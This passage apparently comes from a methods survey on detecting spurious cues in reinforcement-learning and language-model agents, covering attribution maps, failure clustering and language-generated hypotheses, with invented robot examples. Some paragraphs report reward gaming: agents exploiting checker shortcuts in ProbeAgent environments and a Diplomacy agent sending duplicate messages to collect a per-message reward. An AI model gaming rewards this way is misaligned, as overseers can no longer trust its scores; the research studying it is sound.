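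Inspecting maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a way to cluster them, called spectral relevance analysis. It shrinks each map to a small grid, such as 20 × 20, and links it to the maps most similar to it. The links form a matrix W, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 otherwise. D is a diagonal matrix with the number of links each map has. The number of zero eigenvalues of

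L = D − W

equals the number of completely separate groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the analyst looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a sudden jump.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this clustering to a classifier that recognised horses in photographs, and found four groups of maps. In one, the classifier responded to the horse and rider, and in another to hurdles and other riding scenery. The other two groups, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones, were bright over a source tag that appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a car changed the classifier's output from "car" to "horse". Clustering also showed that a second classifier relied on the padding around aeroplane photographs, which the researchers had missed when they inspected the maps by eye.

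The evidence for agents is weaker. Lapuschkin and colleagues also clustered maps from Pinball and Breakout, but they had already found the strategies they describe in those games by inspecting individual maps.

Trajectories also cause two problems that photographs don't. First, successive frames are nearly identical, so the map at step 12 will often be most similar to those at steps 11 and 13, and each cluster may just contain the maps from one episode. Using one frame per level avoids this. Second, objects move. The source tag was always in the same corner, but a lamp can be anywhere in the camera image. A map that highlights a lamp on the left has few bright pixels in common with one that highlights a lamp on the right, so the clustering could put them in different groups.

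### Grouping by content in CoinRun

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, avoid the second problem by grouping features according to what the network detects, regardless of where it appears. They studied a CoinRun agent without memory, so a single frame contained everything it used. Instead of scoring pixels, they scored the activations of a hidden layer by their effect on the predicted value:

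attribution = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα.

A(x) is the list of activations for observation x, and F calculates the value from them. The integral averages the gradient as the activations rise from zero to their actual levels. In the earlier lamp example, the score min(1, 2b) has a gradient of 2 up to half brightness and 0 above it. The average is 1, so the lamp gets full credit for the score even though the gradient at full brightness is 0.

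Hilton and colleagues then used non-negative matrix factorization, which combines many activation channels into a few features. It pools all positions in the image, so coins on the left and right count as the same feature. To label each feature, they looked at the patches of real frames where it responded most strongly. Some features detected coins, others buzzsaws, and others enemies moving left.

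They also selected frames where an action turned out much better or worse than the agent's value estimates implied. In one frame, the predicted chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% because the network had mistaken a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. This combination suits a search for cues because the prediction errors narrow down which frames to examine, and the attribution maps suggest what went wrong in them.

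To check the labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights to remove the buzzsaw feature and ran the edited agent on 10,000 levels. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while other failures barely changed. This is much stronger evidence for the buzzsaw label than a map alone. But when they made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the edited agent must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws that the map had not shown.

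When Hilton and colleagues trained an agent on only 100 levels, its features focused on irrelevant background objects, and it completed just 62–64% of unseen levels. Two researchers judged between 4% and 53% of its features interpretable, compared with 70–96% for agents trained on 100,000 levels. The ratings were subjective, and the researchers could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, but the trend suggests that maps are hardest to read when an agent has overfitted, which should worry anyone using them to find spurious cues.

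Attribution also can't reliably divide credit between features that always occur together. In CoinRun, the coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. If seeing them together should raise the predicted value by 2%, a network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both networks would make the same predictions in training, but their attribution maps would differ. Even if the coin is bright on the map, the agent may not be pursuing it. Langosco and colleagues' agents, trained on a slightly different version of the game, ran past the coin when it was no longer at the end of the level.

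### Following maps over training

A cue that becomes brighter in attribution maps during training is a better candidate for a spurious cue than one that was bright from the start. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared maps of a Breakout network at 200 stages of training, using the same recorded frames, and repeated this for six training runs. The ball became bright first, then the paddle, and then the tunnel, after roughly 40 to 50 stages. Gradient maps of the same networks showed no response to the tunnel, so an analyst who used only gradient maps could have missed it.

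In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) extend this approach to several games and training algorithms. They add up the relevance within each labelled object, average the totals over a fixed set of 50 observations and report each object's share. In Breakout, the bricks' share ended at about 60% for DQN and its variant QR-DQN, but only about 20% for PPO and A2C, which don't learn from stored experience.

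They then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colours of the score and a wall, which had little relevance, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The maps had therefore identified which agents would fail, but they had not shown that colour was the reason, since an agent that used only the bricks' positions could have had the same 60% share.

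A second experiment used Pong with an extra ball that earned no reward. The maps showed some relevance on the extra ball throughout training. The trained agents' behaviour again agreed with the maps, since they still sometimes went after the extra ball when they could reach only one of the two.

Beylier and colleagues' evidence is weaker for a simulated arm that had to press coloured buttons. The arm relied mostly on its sense of its own position, and the buttons had little relevance. When the researchers trained other arms with buttons that moved, the buttons' share of the relevance rose. They interpret this as a sign that the first arm had overfitted to fixed positions. That is plausible, but the evidence compares arms trained on different tasks. Moving the buttons in front of an arm trained with fixed ones would be a more direct test. The difference was clear with relevance propagation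 but inconclusive with gradient maps.

In their appendix, doubling the size of the ball in Pong increased its share of the attribution even in an untrained network. Some objects are bright on the map because they are large or stand out, not because the agent has learned anything about them.

### Turning maps into a testable claim

The analyst can start with frames identified by replay or by a drop in the chance of success, such as the parcel robot's turn at step 12. It is best to take these frames from many levels and average the scores within each level before averaging across levels.

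The same frames should then go through several untrained networks with the same design and different random weights. The figures in this invented example are average shares of the total score on the policy map.

| Part of the image | Share of area | Untrained networks | Trained robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 2% | 6% | 30% |
| Door | 5% | 8% | 12% |
| Carpet | 25% | 40% | 38% |
| Everything else | 68% | 46% | 20% |

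The carpet is the brightest object in the trained robot's attribution map, but it was just as bright before training. The lamp's share of the attribution is smaller but has grown fivefold, so the lamp is the better candidate for a spurious cue. Repeating the comparison with another kind of map would help rule out an artefact of the method. Blurring the lamp and the door together would also be useful, in case each hides the effect of the other.

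Atrey and colleagues suggest writing such a suspicion in a fixed form: a certain object is bright on the map because the agent has learned to recognise something, and this leads to a certain behaviour. In the robot's case, the hypothesis would be that the lamp is bright on the map because the robot has learned to locate lamps, and this makes it turn towards them. To make this testable, the analyst should add what will happen when the lamp moves and what result would count against the claim.

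For example, suppose the robot turns right at only 2% of junctions where the door and lamp are both on the left. The analyst could claim that moving the lamp to the right, with everything else unchanged, will raise this to at least 50% in levels that were not used to make the maps. If the figure stays below 10%, the lamp does not steer the robot at these junctions, even if the map highlights it strongly.

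## Clustering failed episodes

Clustering sorts hundreds of failed episodes into groups, whereas attribution maps help an analyst examine one frame at a time. If one group consists mostly of levels with a displaced lamp, an analyst who looks through it may notice the lamp. Domino applies this approach to labelled images. With trajectories, the analyst also has to decide what to cluster, how to compare episodes of different lengths and how many groups to form.

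### What to cluster

The smallest unit to cluster is a single step. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that turns each step of a language-model agent's run, such as a message or a tool call, into an embedding, then groups the embeddings with k-means. This algorithm assigns every point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups settle. The system can handle millions of steps because it uses a language model only to name the groups. Each run becomes a sequence of groups, such as "read file, edit file, run test", in which an analyst can look for recurring patterns. Dar acknowledges that clustering long text is hard, partly because a step may contain a long block of code unrelated to the behaviour of interest.

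Clustering the parcel robot's failed steps would produce a large cluster of blank-wall observations, because the robot spends most of a failed episode in a dead end. A window covering the last 20 steps before failure has the same problem. Such windows suit collisions, where the cause usually comes shortly before the impact, but the robot's wrong turn comes long before it fails. If replay has identified a decisive step, a window centred on that step is better.

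*PEARL* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) clusters decisions made by language-model agents during training. It pairs runs that share a history but end differently, and finds the first token at which they diverge. It describes each choice by how strongly the network's later layers favoured the chosen token, which takes only 18 numbers for one of the models. Training then penalizes decisions more heavily if they match a recurring pattern among the failures. Success on the normal tasks of AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone and web apps, ranged from 47.0% to 57.7% across four ways of describing the same decisions. The choice of description therefore seems to matter a lot, although each figure comes from one training run and measures how useful the clusters were for training, not whether they were correct.

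An analyst can also cluster a policy's internal activations. *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* (2024) does this for the MountainCar task and interprets one cluster as the agent recognising that the car has enough energy to climb the hill. These clusters can reflect distinctions in the network that a person would not think of, but someone still has to work out what they mean.

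A language model reads or watches each failed episode and describes what went wrong, and the analyst clusters the descriptions. Because the descriptions leave out most of what else happened in the episode, this can group the same mistake, such as a robot's wrong turn, across very different surroundings. However, any error in a description carries over into the clusters.

### Episodes of unequal length

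Most clustering methods need the same number of measurements for every episode. The simplest solution is to use a few summary figures, such as the final position and the distance travelled. *DISEIL* (2026) groups the failures of a block-pushing robot by geometry alone. In one group, the block reached the goal area almost upside down, and in another, the arm never made proper contact with the block. Another option is to record the share of steps that fall into each step cluster, although this discards the order of the steps.

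Dynamic time warping keeps the order. It compares two sequences by allowing one step to match several steps in the other. If d(i, j) is the difference between step i of one episode and step j of the other, the cost of matching the episodes up to those steps is

D(i, j) = d(i, j) + min{D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1), D(i − 1, j − 1)}.

The distance between the position sequences 0, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 0, 1, 2 is zero, because the last position in the shorter sequence matches all three 2s. If the shorter sequence ends at 3 instead, the distance is 3, since each of the three waiting steps adds 1. If a robot waits 88 steps in front of a wall, the episode's distance from other episodes would therefore depend mainly on where the robot waited, unless the analyst first removes repeated frames.

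Grouping whole trajectories often shows how an agent failed but not why. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023) separates a simulated humanoid that fell after just over 70 steps from one that partly recovered at about step 120 and fell at around step 200. In a parking task, the car ran out of time at the wrong angle in one group and hit a parked car in another, and either failure could have many causes.

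### Wall colour or lamp

Suppose the parcel robot's levels have grey, green or white walls, and wall colour has no effect on its success. An analyst clusters the 295 failures twice, once by the average camera image and once by the robot's final position relative to the door. The figures are invented, but the totals match the robot's log.

| Clustered by | Group | Failures | With displaced lamp | Share |
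|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Grey walls | 140 | 95 | 68% |
| Appearance | Green walls | 90 | 61 | 68% |
| Appearance | White walls | 65 | 44 | 68% |
| Final position | Dead end away from the door | 190 | 184 | 97% |
| Final position | Partway along the correct route | 60 | 10 | 17% |
| Final position | At the door | 45 | 6 | 13% |

Walls fill most of the image, so clustering by appearance groups the levels by wall colour. Episodes with displaced lamps make up 68% of every group, the same share as among all failures, so the clustering doesn't single them out. With more groups, the method might simply group the episodes by level.

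Clustering by final position puts nearly all the displaced-lamp failures in one group, even though the log doesn't record where the lamps were. The lamp is out of view by the end of these episodes, so the analyst still has to look at earlier frames to find it. The 184 failures come from at most 25 levels, so they aren't 184 separate confirmations.

### How many groups to form

K-means requires the analyst to choose k. A common guide is the silhouette score. For an episode whose average distance is a to the rest of its own group and b to the nearest other group, the score is

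s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

If a is 2 and b is 8, the score is 0.75. The analyst tries several values of k and keeps the one with the highest average score. In *DISEIL*, this rule most often gave three groups, but the number varied between rounds of data collection. *DISEIL* warns that three is not the number of failure modes.

The analyst can also choose k using the total squared distance from the points to their cluster centres. This total generally falls as k rises, and the analyst picks the "elbow" where the fall slows down. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) applies this rule to the outputs of an agent that decides whether to grant access, and obtains groups of 58 and 37 runs and three single-run groups. It treats these three as negligible, which may be sensible when summarising behaviour, but a rare cue might appear in only one run.

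PEARL uses HDBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions, doesn't need the number of groups in advance, and labels isolated points as noise. It does need a minimum group size, which Yang and colleagues set to 10. When they kept decisions from the whole training run instead of the last 25 updates, one group eventually contained 1,200 of the 1,368 failures. This is another reason not to mix many versions of a policy in one log.

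The rule for choosing k can also determine what the groups represent. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) clusters 700 written descriptions of failures by teams of language-model agents into 16 groups, the smallest number at which each group had one dominant family of tasks. This rule is unsuitable for finding spurious cues because it would separate failures that share a cue but come from different kinds of task.

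### Comparing failures with successes

A feature shared by many failures may be just as common among successes. PEARL therefore also clusters the decisions from successful runs, and discards a group of failures if its centre would belong to a group of successes. In household tasks, one discarded group consisted of decisions to open a closed cabinet to look for something. The agents that did this and failed made their mistakes later, for instance by fetching a mug instead of a cup. Adding the filter raised the success rate by 5.16 percentage points on AppWorld's normal tasks and 3.04 points on its harder ones, again in single training runs.

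However, this filter is too strict for spurious cues. The robot heads for the lamp in thousands of successful episodes, because the lamp is usually over the door. A group of failures in which the robot headed for the lamp would closely resemble a group of successes, so the filter could discard the failures.

Comparing how common a feature is among failures and among successes is safer. The lamp is displaced in 97% of the failures that end in a dead end, but in 1.1% of the successes (50 of 4,705). Grey walls appear in 47% of the failures and should appear in about 47% of the successes. The features must come from before the outcome, since "ended in a dead end" will separate failures from successes whatever the cause.

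Comparing runs of the same task also controls for difficulty. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang et al., 2026) sorted successes and failures into the same 12 categories. It compared 528 sets of runs in which agents attempted a task with no stored experience, with records of earlier runs, or with a "skill", a short set of instructions distilled from those runs. Failures to set up the software environment fell from 5.3% of runs without stored experience to 0.2% with a skill. But agents misapplied or ignored the skill's guidance in 10.0% of runs. A language model assigned the categories, and a person who independently sorted the 238 labels behind them agreed with the model on 95.8%.

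A successful run may also contain poor decisions. Zhao and colleagues cite AgentLens, an earlier study of coding agents, which found that many passing runs succeeded through brittle trial and error. Treating every success as sound behaviour would hide cases where the agent relied on a spurious cue that happened to work.

### Taxonomies from deployment logs

Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, cluster written explanations of robot failures. They start with a window of video around each failure and remove redundant frames. Working backwards from the failure, they keep each frame that differs enough from the last one kept, then do the same working forwards. This would reduce the parcel robot's 88 frames of blank wall to very few, so a window could reach back to the lamp without adding many frames.

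A vision-language model, which accepts images and text, then describes the scene and suggests why the robot failed. Another language model sorts the explanations into categories several times, each time with differently worded instructions, and merges the results into one taxonomy. The same model assigns each failure to the categories that fit or marks it as an outlier.

Gupta and colleagues tested each stage on RoboFail, a collection of 100 simulated and 30 real robot failures in kitchen tasks, which experts had sorted into eight types. A language model judged that the explanations agreed with the experts' in 76% of the simulated cases and 57% of the real ones. Agreement was at most 69% and 43% when frames were taken at fixed intervals.

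A language model rated how similar each discovered category was to each expert category. These ratings gave the taxonomy a combined score of 0.958 out of 1, compared with 0.875 for BERTopic, a standard text-clustering method, with category names written by a language model. Without the step that merges several attempts, the new method averaged 0.849, so its advantage came from merging. The same language model, o4-mini, built the taxonomy and rated it, which could have favoured the method. Assigning individual failures to categories worked well, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 85.5%, compared with 32.4% for choosing the category with the most similar embedding.

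The method was also applied to 1,500 dashcam videos of human drivers' crashes and near misses, and to collisions by a simulated robot in offices. The office categories included thin protruding objects, featureless walls and narrow gaps. After further training on 40,000 samples from places that matched these categories, the robot's failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. With the same number of samples collected uniformly, it fell only to 34%.

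This is good evidence that the categories were useful, but a featureless wall is hard for any camera-based robot to judge, whether or not it has learned a spurious cue. Gupta and colleagues clustered only failures, so the taxonomy doesn't show how often the robot passed such walls safely. They also acknowledge that the explanations can be plausible but wrong.

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker et al., 2026) uses a shorter procedure for agents doing investment-banking tasks. A language model finds the earliest clearly wrong step in each failed run and describes the mistake. People then help to group these descriptions into categories with explicit rules for inclusion, and a language model assigns each mistake to a category. For an agent using GPT-5.4, 41% of the mistakes involved faulty code or spreadsheet formulas, 27% faulty reasoning, 18% giving up on finding data and 13% invented figures.

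### ProbeAgent's groups

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, also generate new tasks to test explanations of failures. They studied 22 configurations of language models and agent software. From 14 tasks in 10 benchmarks, their system built 347 test environments, collected 1,244 explained failures and wrote 536 descriptions of failure modes.

For each failure, a language model records the mistaken action or omission, the stage of the task, the condition that supposedly triggered it, and a correction. The system groups failures by embedding this text, so the groups depend on the proposed cause rather than the task's subject. All the texts describe agent failures, so they are somewhat alike, and the system subtracts their average embedding before comparing them. It links very similar pairs automatically and uses a language model to judge the closest uncertain ones.

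Links alone can form misleading chains. Suppose failure A resembles B and B resembles C, each with a similarity of 0.7, but A and C have a similarity of only 0.1. To prevent such chains, a group K has to satisfy

d_in(K) − d_out(K) ≥ μ,

where d_in is the average similarity of all pairs inside the group, d_out is the highest similarity between any member and any outsider, and μ is a margin. Here d_in is 0.5. If an outsider has a similarity of 0.55 to one of the members, the difference is negative, and the system removes the weakest links until the group splits.

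With μ set to 0.05, this rule divided 961 failures into 505 groups. Without it, there were only 23 groups, one of which contained 650 failures.

A language model then writes a description of each group that must fit every member and exclude the 15 most similar failures outside the group. For example, "stops without delivering the file" could describe an agent that never tried to save its report, but it must not also describe an agent in another group whose attempt to save failed. Of the 565 groups in the full collection, 29 never received a satisfactory description.

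Two people checked the descriptions for 30 failures that the system had not used to form the groups. They saw each failure with its assigned description and, separately, with the description of a similar group. On average they accepted 90.0% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83.3% of the alternatives. The sample is small, but the results support the claim that the descriptions are fairly accurate and specific. The check didn't test whether the proposed triggers caused the failures.

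Most of these failure modes are also not known to be shared. In the full collection, 361 of the 565 groups contain only one failure, so at least 332 of the 536 descriptions are based on one case. Only 27 groups include failures from more than one configuration.

### Testing explanations on sibling tasks

To check whether an error recurs, ProbeAgent builds sibling tasks, which keep the suspected trigger but change details such as the subject, data or file format. If an agent analysed a spreadsheet but didn't save its report, a sibling might require it to query a database and save the result. The same agent attempts each sibling several times, and a language model judges whether it makes the same error.

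An error counts as recurring in a sibling if it appears in any run. If it recurs in at least two-thirds of three or more siblings, Huang and colleagues classify it as agent behaviour. Of 239 proposed explanations, 119 reached this stage:

| Result | Explanations | Share of those tested |
|---|---|---|
| Recurred in at least two-thirds of siblings | 20 | 16.8% |
| Recurred in fewer | 26 | 21.8% |
| Never recurred | 48 | 40.3% |
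| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 | 21.0% |

The 48 explanations that never recurred show why a convincing account of one failure isn't enough. But the rule for positive results is too lenient. If an error strikes a share q of runs whatever the task, the chance of seeing it at least once in three runs is

p = 1 − (1 − q)³.

With three siblings, the chance that at least two count as recurrences is 3p²(1 − p) + p³. The table assumes that the runs are independent.

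| Error rate per run | Chance per sibling | Passes the test | Never recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 18% | 39% |
| 30% | 66% | 73% | 4% |
| 50% | 88% | 96% | 0.2% |

An error that occurs in 30% of runs therefore passes about 73% of the time, even if the trigger has nothing to do with it. Control tasks without the trigger would reveal this, because the error would be just as common there. Huang and colleagues don't report such controls. The 20 positive results are evidence that the agents repeat certain errors, but not that the proposed triggers cause them.

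A better version of the test would pair each sibling with a nearly identical task that lacks the trigger, and compare how often the error occurs in each. If the agent fails to save its report in 60% of runs with the trigger and 10% without it, the trigger probably matters, but it probably doesn't if both figures are 30%.

### What a cluster can reflect

Even a group of very similar failures may cover the hardest part of the environment and have nothing to do with a spurious cue. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) finds compact regions of failure that recur across agents trained with different algorithms in the same environment, and concludes that these regions depend largely on the environment, not the agent. Comparing failures across agents is more useful if the agents trained on different levels, because agents trained on the same levels may share a spurious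 cue.

A group of failures can also reflect missing knowledge or skill. Lau and colleagues tested this by adding banking definitions, conventions and typical reasoning to the agents' instructions, which raised the agents' scores. The extra text may also have made the requests clearer, so lack of knowledge may not explain the whole improvement. Still, an agent that succeeds once someone explains a convention probably didn't fail because of a misleading cue.

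An episode can fail because the checker is faulty. While ProbeAgent's environments were being built, a reviewing model found shortcuts that earned the reward without the intended work in 565 of 1,451 rounds, and checkers with unstated requirements in 255. The system rejects candidates with such faults, but in a manual check of 20 finished environments, one had a wrong expected answer, and six had either a wrong answer or an ambiguous output format. One of the groups contains 11 submissions that the checker rejected because the agent had left a file outside the permitted location. An analyst should confirm that the instructions stated this restriction before looking for a cause in the agent.

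Another group contains eight failures in which agents transferred a customer to a human and then stopped without completing the required closing steps. A spurious cue could explain this if a transfer usually marked the end of the task in training. But the agents might also have overlooked the instruction or never learned the procedure. Distinguishing these explanations would require varying whether a transfer takes place, while keeping the required closing steps the same, and checking whether agents still skip them.

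## Generating natural-language hypotheses about successful and failed episodes

Clustering failures still leaves an analyst to work out what the episodes in each group have in common. The analyst can instead search for a sentence that is true more often of successful episodes than of failed ones, such as "a lamp is over the door". A language model proposes the sentences, and a judge, usually another language model, checks each one against many episodes. This can find patterns that nobody thought to measure, but a sentence can also score well for reasons unrelated to a cue.

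### Scoring a sentence

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) developed this approach in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* to compare two collections of texts. They draw one text at random from each collection and ask which fits the hypothesis better. The score is the share of pairs in which the chosen text comes from the expected collection, so 50% is chance.

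Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, use a simpler score, for which the judge reads one text at a time. Applied to episodes, it is

V(h) = E[T(h, x) | success] − E[T(h, x) | failure],

where T(h, x) is the judge's certainty, from 0 to 1, that sentence h is true of episode x. If the judge only answers yes or no, V is the difference between two rates. The pairwise score is then ½ + V/2, counting ties as half, so both scores rank sentences in the same order.

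Suppose an analyst draws 100 successes and 100 failures at random from the parcel robot's log. A vision-language model describes each episode, and a judge checks five sentences against the descriptions. The lamp appears in each position at the same rates as in the full log, and the other figures are invented.

| Sentence | True of successes | True of failures | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot ends up at the door | 100 | 15 | 0.85 |
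| A lamp is over the door | 99 | 32 | 0.67 |
| The robot plans its route well | 85 | 40 | 0.45 |
| The door is close to the start | 60 | 35 | 0.25 |
| The robot heads for a lamp | 98 | 80 | 0.18 |

The highest-scoring sentence is useless because it only restates the definition of success. The sentence describing the robot's fault, heading for lamps, ranks last. Its score is still positive, so an analyst who trusted it would conclude that heading for lamps is desirable.

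Spurious cues will often look like this, because most successes involve following them. The sentence that reveals the cue describes the situation in which the cue works, not the behaviour of following it. It is the second sentence in the table, and an analyst would have to recognise its importance among sentences that score higher and lower.

### Proposing on one part of the data and verifying on another

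The 2022 system gave GPT-3 five texts from each collection and had it complete a sentence about how the collections differed. Repeating this with other samples produced 60 candidate descriptions. A second model checked them on 400 random pairs, and the system returned the best five. On 54 classification datasets, the best version produced a description close to a human-written one in 76% of cases. A smaller version did so in 61% of cases, but in only 7% without fine-tuning or the checking step.

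The system also found spurious cues in datasets. For example, it reported that spam messages in one dataset contained more hyperlinks. Zhong and colleagues then gave a classifier trained on this dataset ten of their own research messages that contained links. The classifier labelled all ten as spam, but when the researchers removed the links, it labelled none as spam. This is much better evidence of a spurious cue than the difference in link rates, because the researchers changed only the links.

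A model that reads only ten texts will often describe a pattern that appears in them by chance. In the 2023 system, Zhong and colleagues therefore use one half of the data to propose and filter hypotheses and keep the other half for validation. Human judgments on the second half confirmed 13 of 21 selected hypotheses, with an expected share of false findings below 10%.

The scores still shrank: for the five sentences discussed in detail, V ranged from 0.11 to 0.38 when a language model judged the first half, and from 0.08 to 0.16 when people judged the second. The model may have been too willing to answer yes for the expected group. Choosing sentences for their high scores would also inflate the first figures, even with a perfect judge, so an analyst should report only the held-out score.

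Checking candidate hypotheses is worthwhile. In synthetic collections with a planted difference, GPT-4 found the right difference in 27% of cases when a second model checked its proposals, and in 8% when the system picked one of its proposals at random. Newer models should do better, but even a good proposer works from a small sample, so its hypotheses still need checking.

For trajectories, the two halves should contain different tasks or levels, not just different episodes.

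### Summaries, sparse features and interactive tools

A language-model agent's run can contain tens of thousands of words, so a proposer can't read hundreds of them at once. Instead, one model can summarise each run and the proposer can read the summaries. This can reveal patterns that take a whole run to unfold, such as an agent promising peace and attacking later. But the proposer can't find anything the summaries omit, and a summariser told to record strategic decisions will probably omit odd wording or a repeated message.

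Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, select features that predict the outcome before asking a language model to describe them. They turn each text into an embedding and train a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each embedding with a few active features out of many. They then fit a regression that predicts the outcome from these features, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. For each feature with a nonzero weight, a language model compares texts where the feature is active with texts where it is inactive and describes the difference.

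They score a feature by comparing outcomes with and without it:

S(Z) = |E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]|,

where Y is the outcome and Z is 1 if the feature is active. V asks how common a feature is among successes and failures, while S asks how often episodes succeed with and without it. For the lamp's position in the full log, S is 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78.

The difference between V and S matters for rare cues. Suppose only 10 of 5,000 episodes had a displaced lamp, and 8 of those were among the 300 failures. The displaced lamp would appear in 2.7% of failures and almost no successes, so V would have a magnitude of only about 0.03, while S would be about 0.74. It makes sense to calculate both, although S would be very uncertain with only ten such episodes.

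A feature can predict the outcome while its description does not. Movva and colleagues prove that, for outcomes between 0 and 1, the description's score S(Ẑ) differs from the feature's score by at most

δ = (1 − min(recall, precision)) / min(P(Ẑ = 0), P(Z = 0)).

Here Ẑ is 1 if the description is true of the text. Recall is how often the description is true when the feature is active, and precision is how often the feature is active when the description is true. Suppose a feature is active in 10% of runs and has a score of 0.30. If its description has a recall of 0.85 and a precision of 0.90, δ is 0.15/0.90 ≈ 0.17, so the description must score at least 0.13. If the precision were 0.60 instead, the description would be true of about 14% of runs and δ would be 0.40/0.86 ≈ 0.47, so a positive score would no longer be guaranteed.

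On headlines, political speeches and restaurant reviews, 45 of the method's 60 hypotheses were significant, compared with at most 24 for the other methods. *Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are good at listing unknown concepts, and that many simpler methods exist for acting on known ones. This makes sparse autoencoders suitable for finding unsuspected cues, but their features tend to describe local properties of text. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses these features to compare models' responses, and lists differences such as offers of further help, tables and garbled characters.

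Interactive tools let the analyst decide what to ask next. One such tool, Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, combines database queries with a language model that reads transcripts. *Analysis Plans* describes a typical search, in which the model answers a question about one run at a time and a later step groups the answers. Docent can also find tasks on which one model did worse than another, then compare a successful run with a failed one on the same task. According to *Docent Agent*, its reports cite the runs behind each claim, which makes mistakes easier to catch.

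The best evidence for Docent comes from InterCode, a benchmark used to assess cyberattack risks. Docent showed that agents were trying to use software packages that the test environment lacked. When Transluce added the packages, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 68.6% to 78%. This intervention confirmed that the missing packages had caused some failures, though the fault was in the environment rather than in anything the agent had learned.

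Docent's plans are scripts that record each query and reading step, so an analyst can include discarded ideas when correcting for multiple testing.

### The Diplomacy study

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares summaries against sparse features on agents that play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and often betray one another. The researchers trained a Qwen3 language model with GRPO in two runs, one that improved and one that didn't. The runs produced 6,400 trajectories in total, and the main analysis used 900 from the successful run.

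Most of the hypotheses are about differences between early and late training, not between successful and failed episodes. A behaviour may become more common because it helps the agent win, because it earns part of the reward, or because training strengthens it along with something else. The study therefore tests how well these methods find differences, but most of its findings don't explain success. Yan and colleagues also tried reward as the target and found a similar share of significant hypotheses.

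To get the sparse features, they ran the transcripts through a different model, Gemma 3, which has a published sparse autoencoder with about 262,000 features. They correlated each feature's activity in the agent's own text with the training step. A language model then described the most strongly correlated features, discarded the uninteresting ones and grouped the rest by meaning.

Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated the hypotheses without knowing where they came from. Separately, language-model judges read two 250-token excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and guessed which was later. A hypothesis passed if showing it to the judges made their guesses significantly more accurate.

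| Source of hypothesis | Rated helpful | Rated clear | Passed the judges' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 |
| Single sparse features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 |
| Grouped sparse features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 |

The experts preferred the hypotheses from summaries, but these did worst in the test, which is a good reason not to judge hypotheses by how useful they sound. However, the test favoured sparse features, because a short excerpt can show an agent calling itself emperor but usually not a promise followed by a betrayal.

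The tests also seem to have used different amounts of data. A single feature that raised accuracy by 35.0 percentage points was not significant (p = 0.071), but a grouped feature that raised it by 34.0 points was (p < 0.0001). The gap between 26 of 29 and 9 of 20 may therefore reflect sample size as well as quality.

Yan and colleagues also weakened their analysis by pooling the answers of three judges who saw the same pairs. They used McNemar's test, which compares the number of answers that a hypothesis corrects with the number that it makes wrong. If a hypothesis corrects 10 answers and makes 5 wrong among 50 pairs, the p-value is 0.30. If three judges answer identically and the analyst counts all their answers, the numbers become 30 and 15, and the p-value falls to about 0.04 without any new evidence.

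Once the judges had the hypothesis, their agreement beyond chance rose from 0.04 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yan and colleagues use this to justify pooling the judges' answers. The increase does suggest that the judges were responding to the hypothesis, but it also means that each extra judge added less information. With 0.61 as a rough intraclass correlation, 150 answers are worth about 150/(1 + 2 × 0.61) ≈ 68 independent ones. The largest gains, of 34 to 53 points over 50 pairs, would remain significant even if each pair counted once. Weaker findings might not, so the count of 26 significant findings out of 29 is probably too high.

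People benefited less consistently. In a study with 32 volunteers, 7 of 12 hypotheses from sparse features and 1 of 6 from summaries improved guesses about which excerpt came later. A hypothesis about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised accuracy by 52 points, while one about foreign languages lowered it by 28, partly because several excerpts contained no foreign language. The study collected 277 answers, including only about eight per hypothesis with the hypothesis shown, so the figures for individual hypotheses are very uncertain.

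The study's most interesting finding about spurious cues came from following up a feature by hand. The agent received a reward of 0.02 for each message it sent during certain phases, and it learned to send duplicates. It also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. Keyword searches confirmed both patterns. Yan and colleagues suggest that the rewarded habit spread to a similar action. To test this, they could retrain the agent without the message reward and see whether the duplicate diary entries disappear too.

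They also compared the successful training run with the unsuccessful one. A feature linked to correctly ending a phase of the game separated the two runs from batch 6 onward, three batches before their rewards diverged. This is useful for debugging these runs, but comparing only one run of each kind can't show that the feature usually predicts success.

### Testing whether the hypotheses improve play

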